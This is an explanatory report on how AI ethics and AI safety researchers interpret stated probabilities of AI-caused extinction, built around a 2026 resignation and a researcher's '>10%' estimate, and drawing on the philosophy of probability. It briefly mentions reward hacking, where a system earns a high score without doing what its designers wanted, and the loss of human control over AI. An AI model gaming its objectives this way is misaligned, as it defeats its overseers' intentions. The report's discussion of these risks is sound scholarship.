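# How AI ethics and AI safety researchers misread each other's statements of probability

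## The two research communities and the numbers in dispute

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who work in AI safety, which tries to prevent large-scale harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it, often state this estimate as a percentage. Many people who work in AI ethics object to the practice. Their field studies the present harms of AI systems, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, and the power behind those systems. Specialists had argued about the practice for years before a post containing one such percentage drew some 40 million views in September 2026.

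### September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. In another post, he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported over 110 million views for the resignation post, while Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, gave 159 million.

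Coxon's argument was narrower than many summaries suggest. He called the safety work at both companies too weak for the pressure it operates under. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

The percentage came from a colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic. He replied less than an hour and a half later that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. A Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*,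 reported his less widely repeated qualification that today's models were a low risk and that his worry was a superintelligence that would arise from AI systems improving themselves.

Hubinger wrote in his reply that "we" believe AI *could* kill all humans, but he gave the figure above 10% as his own. Within days, reporters conflated the two claims, making small errors that changed what he had asserted. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* described a warning that Hubinger's company believes AI could kill all humans within a decade, which attributes his personal deadline to the company. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* applies the percentage to the possibility of the event, whereas Hubinger had applied it to the event itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction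 math*, changed the deadline to 2030, which was Coxon's date.

Press coverage differed over his motives. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) was alarmed, collecting warnings from nine researchers and executives and asking what had taken them so long. Axios reported that many people saw the warning as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic's planned initial public offering. The Information stressed the trouble the warning might cause for the offering, whereas Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) treated the warning as marketing. The offering went ahead on 19 November and, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026), raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That does not show whether the warning was a gaffe or marketing, since nobody knows what the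 shares would have sold for without it.

Hubinger's ">10%" is a lower bound. Rounded to a single value, his claim becomes "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years," which is the standard example in the rest of this report.

### Two ways of studying AI

The sentence comes from the AI safety tradition, which Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* traces to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would become of humanity if machines surpassed human intelligence. In 2016 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and five co-authors turned this worry into a list of engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, supplied the moral argument for putting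 the risk of extinction first. Much of the field's daily work consists of benchmarks and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

AI ethics grew out of critical theory, the social study of science and technology, and applied ethics. When a system causes harm, a safety researcher will often look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose interests the objective serves and to see old inequities that the system repeats on a larger scale. The typical study examines a system already in use. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared the accuracy of commercial gender classifiers across groups of people.

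That difference also affects how the two communities arrive at numbers. Auditors calculate a classifier's error rate by running it on a set of cases and counting its mistakes. An estimate of a 10% chance of extinction doesn't come from a count. A reader used to error rates may well look for the count behind Hubinger's figure, find none, and conclude that he made it up. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a similar contrast between probabilistic models of risk and structural accounts of harm, which explain injuries by the institutions that produce them. They concluded from 3,550 papers that ethics research has long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety research mostly anticipates risks from capabilities AI systems may develop. They also found shared concerns, notably about transparency and weak governance.

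Forecasting has a special standing among AI safety researchers. In a 2024 study that grew out of work at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argued that AI safety is an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examined four ways the community builds itself up and makes its claims, which were web forums and career advice, research papers, prize competitions, and AI forecasting. If they are right, forecasting is one way members form beliefs and pass them on, and it is ordinary for a member to mention a percentage to a colleague. However, Ahmed and her colleagues did not analyze the ethics community, so their study does not show how those percentages sound to its members. Their account is also not neutral, since they hold that the safety community fuses moral convictions with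 claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand this fusion before they can judge the claims.

The two groups also tend to write their papers separately. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, filtered them by keyword and then with a language model, and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. They linked authors who had written together and found that 83.1% of the links were between authors in the same category. Relatively few people connect the two groups. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58% of the shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author.

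When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random over the same network, the top 1% still accounted for 52.9% of the paths, compared with 58% under the real labels. This suggests that most of the concentration comes from a handful of prolific authors and has little to do with the divide. Reach is a better sign of separation. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, against 21.5% under random labels, which is a moderate gap. Co-authorship also shows only who writes with whom. Two people who have never written a paper together may still understand each other, and the study did not test whether they do.

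The line between the groups is also not sharp. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection as "mixed", because their work matched keywords from both lists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist (someone who makes the far future a leading moral priority) or that AI ethics is only about algorithmic fairness. "AI safety researcher" and "AI ethics researcher" are best understood as describing tendencies, and one person can have both.

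Many of the people who attack p(doom) belong to neither community. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) is by Gold, who builds computing infrastructure for AI. Shendruk writes a newsletter of charts. *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) is by Harford, an economist and columnist who suspects that the number is a poor way to start a serious conversation. Gowers, a mathematician, takes a different approach in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he does not know how worried he ought to be.

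### Credence, calibration and reference class

Three notions from the theory of probability recur throughout the dispute.

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A traveller who is fairly sure of having locked the front door might have a credence of 0.9 that they did. The door is either locked or it isn't, and the 0.9 describes how confident the traveller is, given what they remember. P(doom) is a credence about AI catastrophe, and people usually call a credence of 0.1 "a 10% chance".

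Safety researchers want such numbers partly because they can calculate with them. Gowers gives a simple version of the reasoning: if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, one thousandth of the world's population. The arithmetic works whether the starting credence came from careful modelling or a hunch, which partly explains why one side finds the number useful and the other finds it alarming.

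Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of results. If a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on fifty days, and it rains on about ten of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at 20%. Calibration applies to a record of many forecasts. A single forecast of 10% is consistent with either outcome, so Hubinger's figure cannot be well or badly calibrated by itself. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts' predictions were too vague to check. Harford recounts Tetlock's remedy, which is to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline, and wait. Harford observes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast concerns the death of all humans.

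One way round this is to forecast smaller disasters as well, since people would survive to check the forecasts. Tetlock is part of a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chances of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that the project's forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Those figures conflict with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction within ten years, because anyone who accepts that estimate must think AI at least as likely to kill a billion or more people by 2050. The two sides disagree about the probability itself, so clarifying their terms would not settle the dispute.

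A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new case. Shendruk's example is the plane crash, where the odds of dying are based on more than a hundred years of aviation records. Even then, the forecaster has to choose a class, since scheduled airliners and small private planes give different answers. There is no past case of extinction by AI, so Shendruk infers that the figure is "a hunch with a percent sign". A defender of the figure might use a looser class, such as new technologies in general or species that met a more capable competitor. Those two classes would give very different numbers, and choosing between them would also be a matter of judgement.

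### From shorthand to public question

By December 2023 the term p(doom) had spread far enough that the New York Times called it a "morbid new statistic", a phrase Shendruk quotes. "Statistic" was the wrong word, because p(doom) is a credence, or degree of belief. People in the industry used the term as shorthand that depended on shared background. Axios writes that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can stand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

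"Doom" has no fixed definition either. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Estimates range from 99.99%, by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to 10–20%, by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The computer scientist Yann LeCun calls any estimate a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. It is hard to say how much of this variation comes from different beliefs and how much from different definitions of doom. A number's meaning can also change when others repeat it. Axios reports that Amodei gave a 25% chance to things going "really, really badly", while Shendruk, who defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction, lists him at 10–25%. A colleague could have asked Amodei what he meant, but someone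 who sees the number in a table has only the heading to go by.

Until 2026, most outsiders had not encountered the term. Newton writes that existential risk had been a "fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists", a largely online community devoted to careful reasoning, often in explicit probabilities. After Coxon's resignation, the subject was suddenly widely discussed. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening senators for a briefing on AI's dangers, and by October Harford was calling the term mainstream.

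Almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane or a drug, as Axios points out, and people outside the labs increasingly heard such numbers as a safety alarm, while insiders were used to treating them as a thought experiment. The outsiders were right to hear a warning, since Hubinger plainly meant to give one. But many newcomers had no sense of how loosely the people who give such numbers hold them. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and, in the same interview, that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. A month earlier, Scribner reports, he had told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

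### Two misreadings

Misreading a speaker means believing they asserted something they did not. Someone who understands that Hubinger was reporting a personal credence, and thinks a person in his position should have kept it private, disagrees with him but has not misread him.

One misreading concerns what people claim when they state a probability. When someone says "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years," many AI ethics researchers, and many critics outside both fields, take the speaker to be claiming that a measurement or special insight supports the 10%. Others hear promotion. Gold thinks stating the number is itself a claim to expertise, because most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate. He may be right about the audience, but that doesn't settle whether the speaker has claimed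 expertise. Stanciuc, reporting the same post, was careful to describe the figure as a personal estimate.

The other misreading occurs when someone declines to give a probability. A safety researcher asks for a p(doom), gets a refusal, and concludes that the other person is dodging the question, has not thought about the risk, or does not care. Yet the person may have a definite view, such as that the evidence does not support any particular figure. They may also be alarmed. In a reply that Zeteo collected, Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know what his probabilities were on literal extinction, and he called the current pace of AI development "frankly terrifying".

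## What a speaker asserts by stating a probability

Hubinger introduced his figure with "I personally think", while the standard example, "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years," has no "I". Most people would use either sentence to make the same point, even though the first seems to be about Hubinger and the second about AI. Whether he was claiming expertise depends on what that point is.

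Philosophers have argued for decades about what a speaker asserts by stating a probability, mostly using examples about rain. The definition of "probability" can't settle the question, because the word has several meanings. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) distinguishes five concepts of probability and finds that none covers every legitimate use, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests treating the standard interpretations as analyses of different concepts. A casino manager and someone wondering whether a friend is angry can mean different things by "probably". P(doom) is a number for a single event that has never happened, and a person who states such a number might be doing any of five things.

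### Five readings

On the simplest reading, the speaker is reporting their own state of mind, and the sentence means "my credence that AI will kill everyone within ten years is 0.1." Whether that is true doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. The speaker can get it wrong only by lying or by misjudging their own confidence. Misjudging it is easier than it sounds, since few people can feel the difference between 0.1 and 0.07. A listener who doubts the report will ask whether the speaker really has that credence. Some philosophers define a credence by the bets a person would accept, so someone with a credence of 0.1 would pay up to 10p for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so doubters have to look at other behaviour, such as whether the speaker has quit their job or still pays into a pension.

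A person can also show a state of mind without describing it. Saying "ouch" expresses pain but can't be false, whereas "I am in pain" reports pain and can be. On the expressive reading, someone who says "there is a 10% chance" expresses a degree of confidence without describing anything. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a version of this view in 1950 and developed it in *The Uses of Argument* (1958; updated edition 2003). He held that someone who says "it will probably rain" guardedly commits themselves to the view that it will rain and guardedly lends it their authority. The claim is still that it will rain, and "probably" shows how firmly the speaker stands behind it.

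Price (1981), in *The Problem of the Single Case*, explained probability statements by their effect on the listener. A successful ordinary assertion passes on a full belief. If I tell you that it is raining and you trust me, you come to believe it. Price proposed that "it is probable that" passes on a partial belief in the same way. When a speaker with a credence of 0.1 in extinction from AI states that probability, a trusting listener comes to have the same credence. The listener acquires a view about AI and needn't have any view about the speaker's psychology. Price called such an utterance a partial assertion. He observed that tone of voice alone can pass on a partial belief, as when a doctor says "you've got at least ten years" hesitantly enough for the patient to notice.

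Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, formalizes the expressive reading. He evaluates "it is probably raining" against a state of information, modeled as a set of possibilities with probabilities assigned to them. The sentence is acceptable relative to a state if that state gives rain a probability above 0.5. Someone who says it proposes that everyone in the conversation take such a state as common ground. Likewise, someone who states the standard example proposes common ground on which extinction within ten years has a probability of 0.1.

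If a speaker who states a probability is not describing anything, no fact can make the statement false in the way that a dry street makes "it is raining" false. The speaker can still be insincere or have poor grounds. Toulmin distinguished improper claims from mistaken ones, and someone who had good grounds for saying it would probably rain did nothing improper just because it stayed dry. The natural way to challenge a statement of probability is therefore to ask why anyone should be that confident, or that unconfident.

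On the frequency reading, someone who states a probability is making a claim about how often something happens. *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* defines the probability of an event in a reference class as its frequency within that class. The number is wrong if the count comes out differently, and the obvious challenge to a figure of 10% is "10% of what?" For extinction by AI, there is nothing to count. Richard von Mises, a leading frequency theorist, was untroubled that his definition differed from the everyday meaning of probability, since the physicist's definition of "work" also differs from the everyday one.

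A similar reading treats the 10% as a physical chance that exists whatever anyone believes about it, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next hour. On this reading, the speaker is wrong if the real chance is 3%, and a listener may fairly ask how the speaker measured it. Anyone who hears p(doom) as something like an error rate will naturally ask questions like this. The opposite confusion also occurs. In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue from the AI safety community, one participant complains that scientists asked to explain a confidence interval, which is a frequency notion, usually explain it as a degree of belief.

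On the evidence reading, the 10% measures how strongly the evidence supports the prediction. The economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought of probability as a logical relation, similar to proof but weaker. Evidence proves some claims and supports others to some degree, and that degree doesn't depend on who assesses it. A sincere speaker can therefore be wrong by misjudging the support. Listeners should ask what the evidence is and why it supports 10% rather than 1%.

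Saying which evidence counts is harder. If all the relevant evidence counts, someone has to decide what is relevant. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, compares this with the problem of choosing a reference class. The right class for estimating how long he will live depends on all the evidence relevant to his longevity, and it is unclear how to identify that evidence without already using probabilities. Frequency theorists and evidence theorists therefore face a similar problem with p(doom), where people disagree about whether the fate of less capable species is relevant.

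The fifth and most demanding reading comes from the philosopher Sarah Moss (2018), who argued that a credence can itself be knowledge. Someone with a credence of 0.4 that it is raining may know something by having that credence, just as a person looking out of the window knows that it is raining. MacFarlane (2019) explains in *On Probabilistic Knowledge* that, for Moss, believing that snow is likely is simply having a high credence in snow. She denies that it means holding a belief about chances, frequencies, a body of evidence or anybody's state of mind.

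Moss disagrees with Toulmin about what the speaker puts forward. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* describes two options for the sentence "the probability that P is 0.6". It might have the simple content P, with a degree of belief added, or a complex content that includes the degree. Moss chooses the complex content and represents it as the set of all probability functions that give P the value 0.6. If E is extinction by AI within ten years, the content of the standard example is {μ : μ(E) = 0.1}, where μ stands for any probability function. Hubinger's own ">10%" has the content {μ : μ(E) > 0.1}. Easwaran (2018), in *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a review with the same title as Moss's book, stresses that these functions are abstract mathematical objects and do not represent chances or anyone's evidence.

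Moss holds that a credence, or degree of belief, can be knowledge, and that people should assert only what they know. A speaker who states a 10% chance therefore presents themselves as knowing it, and a listener may ask, "How do you know?" The speaker may lack that knowledge because their credence is wrong or because it is right only by luck. Greco's *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss* gives the lucky guess as the clearest example of a credence that falls short of knowledge.

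### When one person says 2% and another says 20%

Suppose Ana says there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years and Ben says there is a 20% chance. They will almost certainly think they disagree. Ben will call Ana complacent, she will call him alarmist, and each will try to change the other's mind.

The pure report reading, on which speakers only report their states of mind, doesn't explain why people argue about probabilities. Ana's credence is 0.02 and Ben's is 0.2. If they were only reporting these credences, both reports would be true and they would have nothing to argue about, like two people in the same room when one says "I'm cold" and the other says "I'm not". Ana could accept everything Ben told her and keep her own number.

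Adding "I think" to a probability, as Hubinger did, doesn't make it a statement only about the speaker's own mind. If Ben says "I think the shop is closed" and Ana replies "no, it's open until six", she is contradicting him about the shop, and it would be unreasonable for him to answer that he was only telling her what he thought. Relatedly, the philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone asked whether they believe there will be a third world war has to consider the same facts as someone asked whether there will be one.

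The disagreement also has practical consequences. Suppose the question is about an AI disaster that people would survive, rather than extinction. If Ana gives the disaster a 2% probability and Ben gives it 20%, a ticket that pays £100 if it happens is worth £2 to Ana and £20 to Ben. At a price of £10, Ben should buy the ticket and Ana should be glad to sell it, and they would give a friend opposite advice about buying it. One way to test whether a dispute is merely verbal is to forbid the disputed word. Without the word "probability", Ana and Ben would still disagree about the ticket, so their dispute is not merely verbal.

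Expressivists can explain this. Ana and Ben hold credences that no single person could hold at once, and each is recommending theirs to the other. This looks like a disagreement as soon as they have to act together, though some philosophers hesitate to call a mere difference in credence a disagreement. Moss's account gives the same result more formally, since no probability function assigns extinction both 0.02 and 0.2. It also shows which statements conflict. Ana's 2% contradicts Hubinger's ">10%", which is consistent with Ben's 20%.

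The frequency reading explains the disagreement poorly. If Ana's 2% comes from a count of new technologies and Ben's 20% from a count of species that met a more capable competitor, both counts could be correct, and Ana and Ben would only be misunderstanding each other. One of them could insist that only one class is correct for AI, but they would then be arguing about how confident to be, which no count can settle. The chance reading allows for real disagreement, because there would be one physical chance and at most one of them could have it right. However, it means that both are claiming a precise fact that neither can measure, and most people who give a p(doom) would immediately deny claiming that.

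On the evidence reading, whether two probability statements conflict depends on whose evidence the speakers mean. Price's 1983 article *Does "Probably" Modify Sense?* considers two options for the word "probably". If speakers mean the evidence they personally have, then Ana, who has read different papers, can agree that Ben's evidence supports 20% and still hold that the chance is 2%, so their statements don't conflict. The second option is that speakers mean all the evidence anyone could obtain. Against the second option, Price imagined a surgeon who tells a patient that the operation has probably succeeded, adding that tests could settle it but are painful and expensive. The surgeon hasn't seen the results of those tests and can't be making a claim about what they would show. Similarly, people who give a p(doom) know that further research could change their estimate, and they give it anyway.

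Another kind of case counts against reading the sentence as a description of evidence or of the speaker's mind. Yalcin pointed out that "suppose it's raining and it probably isn't raining" makes no sense, although "suppose it's raining and I don't know it's raining" is clear. If "probably" described the speaker's knowledge or evidence, the two should be equally easy to suppose. Much the same is true of the standard example. It is easy to suppose that AI will kill everyone within ten years and that Hubinger's credence in this is 0.1, or that the present evidence supports it only weakly. It is very odd to suppose that AI will kill everyone within ten years and that there is only a 10% chance that it will. The test is less conclusive with "chance" than with "probably", because a listener who thinks of physical chances can make sense of this last supposition by remembering that improbable things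 happen.

Toulmin's version of the expressive reading faces the Frege–Geach problem. Ana, who doesn't think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, can sincerely say "if there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, governments should halt the training of larger models." She isn't expressing 10% confidence, yet "10% chance" must mean the same in her sentence as it does when Ben asserts it. Otherwise nobody could combine her conditional with a 10% estimate and draw the conclusion. Daniel Rothschild argued in *Expressing Credences* (2012) that any reasonable account of how people ascribe graded judgements faces this problem. Yalcin's and Moss's versions are stronger than Toulmin's because they have the beginnings of an answer. Both treat the content of a probability sentence as a condition on probabilities, which "if" can operate on.

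The expressive reading and the knowledge reading are therefore much closer than they first appeared. On both, the speaker puts forward a credence about AI, and a listener who accepts the statement will share that credence. The readings differ on what the speaker needs to put it forward properly.

### "It is 10% likely, but I don't know that it is"

The view that one should assert only what one knows is usually credited to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who defended it in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives the general form of such rules, which is that one may do a certain thing only if one knows the relevant proposition. Someone breaks the rule for assertion by saying "the shop is closed" without knowing that it is, even if the shop turns out to be closed.

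Three familiar facts support the rule. It is normal to respond to a flat statement with "How do you know?", and a speaker who can't answer will usually back down. "The shop is closed, but I don't know that it is" sounds almost self-contradictory, although it could easily be true. And people who hold one ticket in a lottery of a million shouldn't flatly say before the draw that it will lose, because they don't know that, even though the odds are overwhelming. Some philosophers think this rule is too strict and that people often properly assert things they don't know. Others would go further than Williamson. Vollet, in *Certainty and Assertion*, argues that assertion requires certainty, and that how much certainty it requires depends on the context.

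The rule seems at first to cover probabilities as well. "It is 10% likely that AI kills everyone within ten years, but I don't know that it is" sounds odd in the same way as the sentence about the shop. Moss can explain this easily, since the speaker presents themselves as knowing something and then denies it. Price seems to have more trouble, because a rule for assertion shouldn't apply if a speaker who states a probability is not fully asserting anything.

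The oddness supports Moss less than it seems to. Someone who thought the 10% was a frequency or a physical chance would also expect the sentence to sound odd, because on those readings it is an ordinary assertion. Price could say it sounds odd because the speaker offers a credence for others to adopt and then says there is no good reason to adopt it. Small changes of wording also remove most of the oddness. "I'd say 10%, but I don't really know" sounds normal, and Hinton came close to saying it in his BBC interview.

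Moss's critics also give reasons to doubt that knowledge is the right standard for every statement of probability. MacFarlane imagines a fair coin that has landed out of sight. If people ever have probabilistic knowledge, someone who hasn't seen the coin surely knows that it is 0.5 likely to be heads. If they then look and see heads, they know that it is certainly heads, so they must regard it as false that it is 0.5 likely to be heads. Since nobody can know a falsehood, they must also deny that they knew it a moment ago. The same would happen with forecasts about AI. A survivor in 2036 would have to say that nobody in 2026 knew there was a 10% chance, however good their evidence had been, which is a strange criticism to make of a forecaster.

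A second example, from Moss herself, sets a high standard for knowing a probability. The organisers of a rodeo find that 60% of the spectators climbed the fence to avoid paying. They could reasonably have a credence of 0.6 that Elwood, one of the spectators, climbed it. Moss denies that they know he is 60% likely to have done so, since they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistics. Someone who based a p(doom) on how often new technologies had led to disaster would be in a worse position, because AI may well be an exception and it is open to dispute which cases to count. Greco doubts that Moss can apply such a high standard in every conversation, since on her own account what someone can truly be said to know varies with the context.

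But some challenges that begin with "you don't know that" don't address what the speaker asserted. MacFarlane imagines Crito, who holds a lottery ticket, saying that he has probably lost. Euthydemus replies that Crito doesn't know this, because the ticket could easily have been the winner. Crito is rightly baffled. He bought the ticket because it might win, and he still knows that it has probably lost. Replying to p(doom) that "nobody knows the future" is the same mistake, because a person who says 10% has already allowed that things may well turn out fine. The challenge is relevant only if it questions the grounds for the number. Crito's grounds are excellent, since he knows how many tickets there are.

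### Kokotajlo's 20 percent

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, a 2024 episode of Undark magazine's podcast, Borel and Rothschild asked the title question of Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who had worked on forecasting at OpenAI and resigned. He answered that it might, and that he would "probably put, like, I don't know, 20 percent chance of that". He then gave "something like 70 percent" for some sort of catastrophe, which might not kill everyone.

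Kokotajlo said "I don't know" just before giving his number, and nobody hearing the interview would think he had contradicted himself. His statement would be very strange if stating a probability meant presenting oneself as knowing it. The simplest explanation is that he was guessing and marked the number as a guess. People may guess without knowing if they make clear that they are guessing, just as a quiz contestant may shout out an answer they are unsure of.

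A defender of the knowledge reading could reply that perhaps "I don't know" applied only to the exact figure, and Kokotajlo did claim to know something rougher, such as that the chance is nowhere near zero. Moss allows for such loose speech. Easwaran explains that she compares ordinary claims to know something with an announcement that a meeting will start at 3:00, which nobody takes to mean 3:00 to the second. This reply would fit the rest of the interview, where Kokotajlo seems willing to stand behind some numbers more firmly than others. When asked when somebody would build artificial general intelligence, AI as capable as humans across the board, he gave a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and called it the "bottom line" of his current estimate, without saying "I don't know".

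The word "guess" also raises a difficulty for the pure expressive reading, because a guess can be right or wrong about something. If a p(doom) only expressed the speaker's confidence, it is hard to see what Kokotajlo could have been unsure of except his own state of mind. He may have been unsure of that, since turning a vague worry into a percentage is difficult. But it seems more likely that he was unsure how worried the evidence ought to make him. On that interpretation, his number should be judged against the evidence, even though he wasn't describing the evidence when he stated it.

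The other guest on the episode, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, answered the title question with "I would have to say no." He argued that people who say human-level AI is near, and people who predict doom, have been wrong for 70 years, and asked why anyone should think they are right this time. Whether or not that argument succeeds, it is the right kind of objection, because a poor track record gives listeners a reason not to share the forecasters' confidence. If Kokotajlo had only been reporting how confident he felt, the record would have been irrelevant, since nobody doubted that he was about 20% confident.

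### What listeners may still ask

These cases rule out the frequency reading as an account of p(doom), and the physical-chance version fits only a speaker who means to claim that there is a measurable tendency in the world. The report reading fits a few special settings, such as a survey that asks people for their credences in order to study the people. In other settings, a speaker who states the standard example is offering others a credence about AI. They claim more by saying it flatly, which comes close to claiming to know, than by mumbling it, which is closer to guessing. Either way, the speaker implies that there is some reason to be roughly that confident. *On Understanding “Probably” and Other Modal Qualifiers* makes a similar point about "probably", treating it as a guide to action that depends on what it is reasonable to expect.

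When asked for data, safety researchers often answer that the number is only their credence. This is a fair reply to "10% of what?", which misreads the number as a claim to have counted something. People give sensible probabilities to one-off events all the time, as defenders of the practice such as the blogger Scott Alexander argue. But the reply doesn't answer "why 10% and not 1%?", which is a question about the credence itself. If a doctor says "you probably won't need surgery" and the patient asks why, the doctor can't just reply that this is a degree of belief. The patient already knows that and wants to know whether to believe it too.

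On Price's account, a partial belief passes from one person to another only if the speaker is sincere and the listener believes this, trusts the speaker's judgement on the matter, and thinks they have no better evidence of their own. Coxon's and Hubinger's phrase "earnestly believe" is about sincerity, which readers who suspected a marketing stunt had doubted. An AI ethics researcher may accept that Hubinger is sincere and still doubt his judgement, or think that years of studying how AI companies behave have given them better evidence than he has. Such a listener can reasonably ask what he has seen that they have not, because they need to know this before they can adopt his belief.

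## What a probability says about the evidence behind it

Hubinger gave no indication in his post of how much evidence he had for his ">10%", or of what would change his mind. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks a probability needn't come with that information, and that anyone who wants it should ask. He argues this in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), which defends giving probabilities to events that nobody can repeat or easily model, such as a Mars landing before 2050 or the destruction of humanity by AI.

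### Alexander's argument

Alexander imagines a team of experts that studies whether people can reach Mars by 2050 and reports that it is "very unlikely". Nobody would complain that the team hadn't calculated this from a mathematical model. But the same phrase also describes reaching Pluto by 2050, or the Andromeda Galaxy, which would take entirely new physics. To distinguish these, the team could invent finer phrases and hope that everyone understands them the same way, or it could use percentages. "Likely" and "unlikely" give two options, while whole percentages give about a hundred. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance and a 25% chance, though "unlikely" covers both.

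The finer scale is useful only if people can judge finely enough to use it. Alexander says that people who often use probabilities tend to be well calibrated, and that the last digit is informative when superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, give a figure like 23%. The evidence is weaker for everybody else. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, reports that rounding to the nearest ten percentage points measurably worsened superforecasters' scores, while rounding to the nearest five did not. Even rounding to the nearest ten did not measurably worsen ordinary forecasters' scores. Lewis suspects that they lost something too small to detect, which is plausible, since rounding discards information. Few people who give a p(doom) could justify saying 12% rather than 10%. The difference between 10% and 1% matters much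 more, and calling both "unlikely" would hide it.

Alexander asks for the probability of heads in three cases. In the first, the coin is fair. In the second, you suspect the coin is biased but don't know which way. In the third, the "coin" may be a die, a roulette wheel or a presidential election, and Alexander has sorted its outcomes into two groups and secretly labelled one "heads". The answer is 50% every time, although you know a lot about the fair coin and almost nothing about the third process. He concludes that 50% describes the balance between the outcomes and has nothing to do with how much anyone knows.

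Alexander thinks ordinary speech works the same way. He would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism, because of dozens of excellent studies. He would also answer "no" if asked whether drinking monkey blood does, because nobody has ever suggested it and it would be weird if it were true. A philosopher who has spent a lifetime on the existence of God and a teenager who has spent two seconds on it can both correctly say "I'm not sure". If people want to know how much evidence is behind his "no", he writes, "they can ask, and I'll tell them."

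A critic might accept all this and still deny that the number is the chance of anything. In reply, Alexander imagines Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who win contests and advise businesses, saying that Joe Biden is 17% likely to be impeached. Events they put at 17% happen about 17% of the time. Prediction markets and other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, the number changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who always added five points. Alexander thinks the natural name for such a number is "the chance of impeachment". Anyone with a metaphysical objection may call it a "shmrobability", he says, provided they treat it exactly like a probability. In this sense, he puts the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%.

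The argument is weakest for that last example, p(doom), which lacks most of the features that justified calling Samotsvety's figure a probability. Informed estimates do not converge, and Yampolskiy's and LeCun's are far apart. Nobody can check how well calibrated the estimates are, and no trader could profit from knowing the right one. Alexander accepts that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about impeachment, which they hold more lightly than a forecast of rain. He may be right that a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion, but someone who hears 17% from Samotsvety and 20% from Alexander can't tell from the figures that only Samotsvety has a track record.

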